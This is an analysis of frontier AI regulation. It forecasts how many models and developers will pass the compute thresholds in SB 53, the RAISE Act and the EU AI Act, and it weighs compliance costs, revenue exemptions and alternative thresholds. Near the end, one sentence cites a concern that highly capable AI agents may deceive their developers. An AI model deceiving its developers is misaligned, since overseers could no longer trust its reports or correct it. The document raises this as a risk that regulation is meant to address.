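A hypothetical example shows why the counts grow so fast. Suppose developers use 6 × 10^27 operations for training in one year, split equally among three sizes of model: 2 × 10^27, 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^25 operations. They can train one model of the largest size, ten of the middle size and a hundred of the smallest, so eleven models are above 10^26. If the total later grows tenfold and developers divide it in the same way, every model is ten times larger and 111 are above 10^26, although the industry is no less concentrated than before.

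The result depends heavily on the share of AI compute that goes to training, which Kumar and Manning put at about 40%. That looks high if it means final training runs, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that most of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and OpenAI needed still more compute to serve its customers. In the formula above, halving the training total halves the number of models in every band, so a true share of 20% would cut the median of 81 to very roughly 40. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI companies publish how they allocate compute. If they did, forecasters could replace this assumption with data.

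### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run instead of the total. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying the cost of the biggest training cluster by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. In its median scenario, spending on the cluster roughly triples each year, and with cheaper chips and longer runs, compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, when a few models were close to the top and many were far below it. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above each threshold. Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

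The scenarios differ in three inputs, shown in the first three rows.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
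| **Models above 10^26 by the start of 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 and then stop increasing their investment, perhaps because AI progress disappoints them. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a decade, and many companies keep up with the leader. Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for this training. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, around half of what Epoch AI expected AI data centers to have. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts, which matches the highest outside projection Epoch AI found and leaves almost nothing for running the finished models. Epoch AI called that plausible but unlikely, so 528 is better understood as a ceiling than as one of three equally likely outcomes.

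Epoch AI's median forecast is that 80 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast reaches 80 about a year later.

Epoch AI also tested which inputs most affect the counts. In the early years, the counts depend mainly on how many developers train models close in size to the largest one. By 2030 this hardly matters, because in most scenarios 10^26 has become an ordinary size and most models above it are far from the frontier. The total number of models and the distribution of compute among them matter throughout. Using the distribution from an unusual year instead of the historical one could change the counts by up to a factor of two. Chip efficiency and the length of training runs make little difference, because their plausible ranges are much narrower than the range for investment.

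Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method by using old data to predict the number of new models in 2024. With data up to 2022, its predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These results are respectable, but few models were above the top thresholds at the time, so an error of five could be a large share of the true number.

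### Models that the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they share its gaps. They don't count a large model that a company trains and keeps secret, though the company may still have duties in California.

The gaps are wider among smaller models. Only 84 of the 324 known models above 10^23 operations were both notable and had a compute estimate, so Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds a hundred to a thousand times below the frontier. In its median scenario, the first models above 10^28 appear in 2028, which would put the EU's threshold of 10^25 about a thousand times below the frontier. Forecasts for the EU's threshold are therefore more likely to leave out models than forecasts for California's, and the missing models would tend to come from less prominent developers.

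Epoch AI also leaves out fine-tuned versions, because it counts only new training runs. This doesn't affect the number of companies when one company makes all the versions. But if a second company modifies a model heavily enough to become a provider under the EU's rules, neither forecast would include that company. Such cases could become more common as developers put more of their compute into later training.

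Epoch AI also left algorithmic progress out of its model because it found little evidence on how better methods affect investment. Better methods could lead developers to spend more, since each training run achieves more, or could let them reach their goals with smaller runs.

### Where the count stands at the end of 2026

Three models are above 10^26 according to published estimates. Epoch AI's forecasts for the start of 2027 were about 10, 30 and 80, so its conservative scenario is the nearest. The comparison is unfair to the forecast, though, because most leading models of 2026 have no published compute estimate, and Epoch AI was predicting how many models would have one.

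Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the true number is also low. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them much less. These include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore directly comparable with California's threshold.

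McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. The earlier guess of 2 to 5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.5 now looks too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, but that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above it. The word "most" allows for some larger models, and Anthropic has published the framework that SB 53 requires only of large frontier developers. So the announcement lowers the likely number of models above California's threshold but doesn't remove Anthropic from the list of covered companies.

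It also means that SB 53's duties for individual frontier models, such as the release report, don't apply to most of this year's Claude models.

If each of the five companies that have very probably passed 10^26 had trained two separate models above it, the real total would be ten, as in the conservative scenario. The companies would need to average six each to reach the median scenario's 30. That seems unlikely given what Anthropic has disclosed, though the other companies may train larger models.

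The count is low for a different reason than in the conservative scenario, where the largest cluster still costs only $30 billion in 2030. Epoch AI already puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. That figure may include more than the computing equipment covered by Epoch AI's forecast, but investment has clearly not stalled. The center has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four days at the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.

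Companies could therefore have trained many more models of this size and apparently used their chips for other things. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year after Grok-3, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. That is about four times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of. An unpublished run may have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

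The number of notable models has not grown as Epoch AI's median scenario assumed, either. In that scenario, the number of notable models with compute estimates grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey that uses Epoch AI's database, counted 95 notable models released in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. The 2025 figure may still rise, because models often enter the database long after their release.

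The same survey found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, its share of that capacity would rise by about 40% every year. Developers can keep that up for a while, but eventually a single run would take the chips they need for everything else.

Published estimates put at least 36 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the true number must be considerably higher. The low end of Kumar and Manning's range is 103 models by the end of 2028, which would require 67 more in two years. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list appeared over a little more than two years, so the pace would have to double. That is quite possible, since many of the 2026 models without an estimate are probably above the threshold. Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models.

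Epoch AI's forecast of 235 models above 10^26 by 2030 now requires much faster growth than it did originally, and its conservative figure of 61 looks closer to the current trend. The long-range forecasts could still prove right, because investment is high enough for the number of models to climb quickly if developers decide that larger runs are worth the money again.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

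The growth in these forecasts comes from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs get bigger. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this threshold stays between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

In the invented example, the number of models above 10^26 rose from 11 to 111 when total compute grew tenfold, while the number with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute stayed at 11. A moving threshold measures how many models are close to the largest, but the count above a fixed threshold also rises as compute grows across the industry.

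The actual count for 2025 seems to be lower than the forecast. By Epoch AI's estimates, six models from three companies each used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model known at the time: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, and Epoch had none for Google's newest models.

Epoch AI's database uses another kind of moving threshold, counting a model as "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. A law could adopt either rule, but developers would then have to know how much compute their rivals used, which rivals usually keep secret. A regulator that receives the figures in confidence, as the European Commission does, could calculate the threshold and publish it once a year.

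If a single company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the moving threshold would rise to 10^27 and release every competitor below that from its duties, even though their models were as dangerous as before. A law could prevent this by letting the threshold rise only gradually.

A compute threshold that moves with the largest training run would still miss capable models trained with little compute. If the largest run is now around 10^27 FLOP, as press reports suggest, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26 FLOP. Most of this year's Claude models would be below it, including some at the frontier. McCandlish concludes that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

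Neither the EU nor California adjusts its threshold automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and then review it periodically. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick treats the state's yearly review of its definitions as a response to this kind of "scope creep", but the review leads only to recommendations.

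### From models to developers

Lawyers writing on JD Supra in 2025 cited a recent projection and expected the number of models above SB 53's threshold to rise quickly, "bringing far more companies into the scope" of the law. They may be right about companies, but a projection of models doesn't establish that, because one company can develop many models. For example, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25. According to IT之家, Anthropic thinks the change might affect it more than most developers, because it believes that it trains more efficiently and has more models between the two thresholds. Covering those additional Claude models wouldn't increase the number of companies covered, since Anthropic is covered already.

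Epoch AI says that the number of developers still needs to be forecast. The 33 models on its list came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each, though OpenAI had eight. Dividing the forecast model counts by 2.75 gives a rough estimate of the number of developers. That estimate is probably too high, because the same companies keep adding models to a cumulative count. Dividing by eight instead assumes that the average developer will eventually have as many large models as OpenAI had on that list.

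Neither group of forecasters made the estimates in this table. The bracketed ranges come from the 90% ranges or from the conservative and aggressive scenarios.

| Forecast | Models | Developers, at 8 models each | Developers, at 2.75 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 21 (13–38) | 60 (37–111) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 10 (6–19) | 29 (16–54) |
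| Epoch AI, above 10^26, start of 2030 | 235 (61–528) | 29 (8–66) | 85 (22–192) |

The last column looks too high for 2030. Stanford HAI's chart of the organizations behind the notable models of 2025 lists only 15 companies, plus four universities and one nonprofit. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI were involved in 54 of the 95 models. The chart may leave out a few organizations with one model each. Even so, for 85 developers to pass 10^26 by 2030, the number of companies training very large models would have to be several times the number that now train notable models of any size.

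Some new developers will appear as the cost of a training run falls, and they will lower the average number of models per developer because each starts with one model. Later data added three models above 10^25 FLOP to Epoch AI's list, and only one new developer, Alibaba. That is close to the earlier ratio of models to developers, but three models are too few to show a trend.

If Kumar and Manning's median is right, 10 to 30 developers above 10^26 by the end of 2028 seems a reasonable estimate. The bottom half of that range is more likely because the count of models is running below their forecast. The same reasoning gives roughly 20 to 60 developers above 10^25. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers, so even the low end would exceed their assumption unless many of these developers stay out of the EU market or persuade the Commission to exempt their models.

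### How a revenue test slows the growth

In California and New York, the $500 million revenue test puts new developers that rely on investors' money in the tier with fewer requirements. If 20 developers had passed 10^26 and eight of them had less than $500 million in revenue, only 12 would have to write and publish a safety framework, however many models the other eight had trained.

The revenue test slows the growth less than one might expect, because companies that can afford such training runs usually have high revenue. Of the 17 developers in the earlier comparison of compute and revenue, 12 had revenue above $500 million in 2025. If the same share held among 10 to 30 developers, 7 to 21 would have full duties and 3 to 9 would have light ones. The real share with full duties could be lower, since most of the largest companies are already on the list and many newcomers will be startups,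 though some of those startups may soon earn enough to face full duties.

A revenue test also can't reduce the number of developers with at least some duties under SB 53, so that number will grow as fast as the number of frontier developers.

The EU has no such test, so the number of providers with full duties grows whenever another provider's model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Only the Commission can slow that growth, by accepting providers' arguments that their models pose no systemic risk or by raising the threshold. Arguing over individual models takes time for both providers and the Commission, and with 20 to 60 providers the Commission could face many more of these arguments.

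Raising the threshold would work faster, but the effect would be temporary. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising it to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. That is still more than twice the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list for the present threshold.

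## Whether a small number of covered firms answers the charge

Defenders of frontier AI laws use the small number of covered companies to show that the laws don't shield big firms from competition. Set out in full, their argument has three claims:

1. Frontier duties fall only on rich companies.
2. The duties therefore raise costs for established companies and not for newcomers.
3. The laws therefore don't help established companies keep their position.

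*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, explains why the first claim is plausible. The most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules aimed at them automatically exempt smaller developers. In 2024 thezvi wrote that SB 1047 "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech". Similarly, Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) does not describe either state's law as applying to small developers.

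The claim is right about the full duties in California and New York, but it is too strong for SB 1047 and the EU's systemic-risk tier, which make no exception for a well-funded startup with little revenue.

The step to the third claim is weaker because a count of five covered companies can't show that a law is harmless to competition. The count would also be five if the law had deterred every other company. The market was already concentrated before any of these laws existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the dominance of a few large companies to the high cost of developing AI. A better test would compare how many companies start training frontier models with and without the law, but SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months.

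The laws exempt ordinary startups, but a startup that builds an app on someone else's model doesn't compete with OpenAI to develop frontier models. Companies like Mistral and DeepSeek might, and they are much closer to the thresholds. If the worry is concentration among frontier developers, the exemption is mostly irrelevant, and how much the duties would cost a serious challenger matters more.

### What compliance costs

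Good figures on compliance work are scarce. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, uses estimates generated by leading language models prompted to read the RAISE Act. The estimates range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
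|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical startup | $60 million | 0.36–0.94% |
| A company at SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.04–0.11% |
| Anthropic, on its 2025 projection | $4.5 billion | 0.005–0.012% |
| The hypothetical conglomerate | $10 billion | 0.002–0.006% |

Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost burdens smaller firms more. As a share of revenue, it is about 167 times as large for the startup as for the conglomerate. But it is still below 1% of the startup's revenue, and the startup's $150 million training run cost over 260 times the highest estimate of the compliance cost. A company that can afford such a run is unlikely to abandon it to avoid that cost.

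The estimate could be badly wrong. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls such figures "notoriously unreliable", and AEI suspects that official projections are too low. If the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, it would be $5.6 million, or about 1% of revenue for the company at the threshold but over 9% for the startup. A revenue exemption is therefore most useful if compliance costs much more than expected.

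The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which recommended stricter rules than EU negotiators were then considering, also found low compliance costs. Under the most demanding proposal at the time, it estimated the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. A developer that had invested $20 million in a model would pay at most $268,000.

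Established developers may pay less than these figures suggest because they already do much of the required work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that disclosure is cheaper when companies already produce the information for their own use, and that incident reporting costs a company money only when an incident happens. Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow. A newcomer has to build those practices from scratch, so even a law with low compliance costs can slightly favor the leaders. In California and New York, however, a newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue avoids most of the work.

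Penalties could cost far more than paperwork. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For the startup, those maximums are $15 million and $45 million, or a quarter and three-quarters of its yearly revenue. The same fines for the same model would have had little effect on Google. thezvi points out that the final bill allowed these fines only after actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

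The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for repeat violations. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and fines only large frontier developers. The startup is therefore much safer under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047.

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of every size. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson warns that an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and get a court order that blocks the dismissal for months. This could hurt a small laboratory more than a large one. But the problem is limited because the protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents.

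### Effects on companies outside the law

A law can also affect startups that have no duties under it. thezvi saw only one serious way SB 1047 could do this, which was that a developer such as Meta might withhold the weights of a future model that startups would otherwise use. Fei-Fei Li worried that universities would lose access to models in the same way.

thezvi answered that a developer would have to hold a model back only if it couldn't take reasonable care against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Existing liability law already required reasonable care, so such a release would have been unwise anyway. As for universities, thezvi noted that most academic work doesn't use frontier models, because running them costs too much.

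This answer assumes that developers judge their legal risk accurately. A company that gives away its model's weights bears the liability but receives only part of the benefit, so its lawyers may block a release that a court would have accepted. Some loss to startups was therefore plausible, though nobody can measure it because SB 1047 never took effect.

The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which has no general duty of reasonable care. It is stronger in the EU, where the safety duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open models.

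Covered developers can also pass on duties to their customers by contract. SB 53's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents gives them a reason to require customers to report misuse quickly. They might also demand security checks, or compensation if a customer's product causes harm. Such terms could cost a startup more than the law costs its supplier. But AI companies had reasons to restrict misuse long before SB 53, so it would be hard to tell which terms the law had caused.

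Higher prices are a smaller worry. If Anthropic spent $562,000 on compliance and spread all of it across its projected 2025 revenue, a startup that bought $1 million of its services a year would pay about $125 more. In return, the startup would get public information about the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks, which it could use to compare suppliers.

Startups also hope to sell to large technology companies, and thezvi conceded that SB 1047 might slightly reduce the buyers' interest. SB 53 could have a similar effect, because a frontier startup with light duties takes on the full set when a rich company acquires control of it. But a buyer like Google already has a safety framework, so the extra work should seldom affect the price.

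### The cliff at the threshold

Chilson also objects to thresholds as such, because a law that imposes costs on some companies and not on others doing the same thing distorts the market. Near the threshold, a small increase in size brings a sudden increase in duties, known as the cliff effect. This gives a company a reason to stop growing, which leaves fewer challengers able to compete with the largest firms.

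Chilson's example, which the article mentions only in passing, is France's fifty-employee threshold, a standard case in economics. French companies take on additional labor-law duties when they reach 50 employees, and unusually many stay just below that size.

SB 53's revenue threshold gives companies much less reason to stay below it than the French threshold does. A French firm can avoid the duties by not hiring one more person. An AI company with revenue of $490 million that expects to reach $600 million would have to turn away at least $100 million in sales. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would give up $10 million to avoid compliance costs of perhaps $500,000, or $5.6 million on the pessimistic assumption, and few companies would do that.

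The compute threshold is more like the French one. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.01 × 10^26 and get nearly the same model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect compute thresholds to encourage this kind of gaming. They add that regulators might respond by auditing how companies train their models, which would create more work for everyone without improving safety.

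In California, a low-revenue company would gain little by stopping just short of the threshold, because it would avoid only the light duties. A high-revenue company that has never trained a frontier model would gain more. The incentive is strongest in the EU, where a provider that stays just under 10^25 avoids all of the tier's safety duties, whatever its revenue. The estimate that puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below that threshold is far too rough to show whether DeepSeek was avoiding it. Stopping just short barely weakens a model, so it would probably harm the law's coverage more than it would harm competition.

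Chilson also warns that thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. For example, a large retailer might pay a startup it doesn't control to train a frontier model, and the startup would have only light duties. The arrangement might not work, because SB 53 also covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A retailer that ordered the training run and paid for the compute could well fit that description.

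### An exemption that may not last

To Chilson, the Legislature's finding that smaller companies may one day need further legislation is nearly an admission that the exemption is provisional. Companies that depend on it should plan for it to narrow or disappear once there is the political will.

So far, though, California has moved in the other direction. Wiener's 2025 amendments raised the revenue threshold, cut the maximum fine and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A serious accident involving a small developer's model could quickly reverse the trend. thezvi argued in 2024 that legislators acting in a crisis would probably write a much harsher law than SB 1047.

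Any legislature can repeal an exemption, so the possibility of repeal alone is a weak objection. The objection's strength also depends on which duties the startup would then face. If New York or California extended its present full duties to the startup, the likely cost would be under 1% of revenue. Investors have more reason to fear that the startup would lose the exemption and face stricter duties at the same time.

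Investors may also fear changes that the law doesn't allow. In an informal survey reported by thezvi, only about a quarter of people were confident that nobody could lower SB 1047's $100 million threshold without a new law. A startup could therefore have trouble raising money because investors misunderstood the bill. Better explanations would help with that. In the EU, however, the uncertainty is partly real, because the Commission can designate a small developer's model without new legislation.

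### Do the laws cover too few developers?

Governor Newsom made almost the opposite complaint in his veto message on SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

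Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it uses the same 10^26 compute threshold and doesn't depend on how people use a model. The new law requires much less of developers, which addresses his concern about strict rules for harmless functions. It does little about dangerous smaller models, apart from the yearly review of its definitions.

Chilson finds the revenue test inconsistent with the law's purpose. A model that is dangerous because of its capabilities is no safer because a small company trained it. Chilson accepts that the exemption has a practical justification, since it may stop the law from becoming a barrier that protects the largest firms. But Chilson attributes the exemption to Wiener's need for political support rather than to any principle about risk.

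Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true of small companies in general, but the compute test already excludes nearly all of them.

A better defense is that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Yet SB 53 concerns accidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If full duties cost the startup $562,000 a year, they would be worth the expense on average if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by about 1 in 1,800. Chilson doubts that the duties reduce risk much for companies of any size, which is a reason to repeal them. Someone who thinks they work well has little reason to exempt a small developer whose model is as dangerous as a large one's.

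The exemption may also do little to reduce safety at present, because no developer is known to be in the lighter tier. That defense will weaken if more startups cross the threshold.

Business groups used the same inconsistency to argue for wider coverage. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model.

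The last two groups represent many large technology companies, so their request looks like what critics of regulatory capture would predict: established firms asking the state to regulate their smaller rivals. But the same letter also asked for lower fines and more time to correct mistakes, so the groups may have just wanted a weaker bill or none at all. The legislators kept the revenue threshold.

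Covering fewer companies weakens the charge that a law burdens challengers but strengthens the charge that it may miss dangerous models. How much risk the law misses depends on how that risk is distributed among developers. Suppose it covers five of 17 developers. If those five account for 90% of the catastrophic risk, the law misses 10%, but if all 17 are equally risky, it misses 71%.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the companies at the frontier pose distinctive risks, such as highly capable AI agents that deceive their developers. They also worry that covering too many companies would spread the government's few experts too thinly. But they concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the leading companies wouldn't be enough. They have no good answer for that. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten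 personal liberty, so they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

The conflict is also less severe when the duties cost little to meet. SB 53's lighter duties should hardly affect a startup's ability to compete, so California could extend them to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without giving the largest firms much of an advantage. The choice is harder for expensive duties such as independent audits, which are the most likely to hold back a challenger.

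### Other ways to choose who is covered

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from another area of law. The last two columns apply them to AI.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When an AI developer would know its status | Effect on a small AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | US workplace rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs | Before training | Exempt, even if its model is dangerous |
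| The cost or compute | US clean-air rules require permits for plants above a set amount of emissions | Usually before training | Exempt unless it trains a very large model |
| The model's properties | US law limits the lead in children's products | After testing | Covered if its model has dangerous abilities |
| The model's impact | The EU has stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there | After release | Covered if its model is widely used |

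The report recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. An exemption based on revenue or staff makes sense for protecting startups, and tests of dangerous abilities for preventing misuse. SB 53 has both purposes, but its two tests are joined by "and", so protecting small firms takes priority when the purposes conflict.

The report points to the EU's Annex XIII as an example of mixed criteria. The Commission can use these criteria to reach a risky model from a small company, so they address Newsom's objection better than either state's law does. But small developers can be less certain that they are exempt, and some may learn only after release that they have duties, when it is too late to comply with rules about training.

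The experts also want outsiders to be able to verify whether a company meets the test. They cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. As a result, few complied. Outsiders can sometimes repeat tests of a model's abilities, but they may not know how many people use an open model, and its developer may not know either.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company as a whole. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They think five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so the law would cover a similar number of companies to the five that probably have full duties under SB 53. A threshold based on AI spending also avoids a problem with total revenue, because it would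 exclude a bank with $20 billion in sales unless the bank invested heavily in developing AI.

Regulating by company would change what the duties cover more than how many companies have them. SB 53 covers Anthropic but doesn't require release reports for most of this year's Claude models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, Anthropic could have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and on practices not tied to a particular model, such as how it protects secret algorithms. The approach would also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

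The test would exempt the hypothetical startup unless its spending on AI research reached $1 billion. The startup that had raised $3 billion might well spend that much, and would then have full duties despite its low revenue. The duties would still begin all at once at $1 billion, but a company spending that much could easily afford the compliance costs estimated for New York.

A developer might try to avoid the test by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and bankruptcy law. With so few companies near the frontier, such a scheme would also be easy to notice.

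The proposed threshold of $1 billion in annual AI research spending addresses the concern about startups at least as well as SB 53 does, but it doesn't address Newsom's concern that small models can be dangerous. A developer like DeepSeek could build a highly capable model while spending less than that, and it would not be covered. AI research spending suits the industry better than revenue or staff numbers, but it still measures a company's resources rather than the danger of its models.

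The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, would tie coverage to model capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition with the private sector and keep it up to date. A capability-based definition could cover a dangerous model from a small company and exempt a harmless one from a large company, so the number of covered firms would depend on what their models could do.

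A capability threshold also has a serious weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. thezvi adds that a developer could easily make its model fail a particular test. An early version of SB 1047 relied on capabilities and drew heavy criticism, which is part of why the bill's drafters turned to compute and cost. Independent testing would reduce the problem, but someone would first have to decide which models to test, and the easiest way to do that is still by compute.
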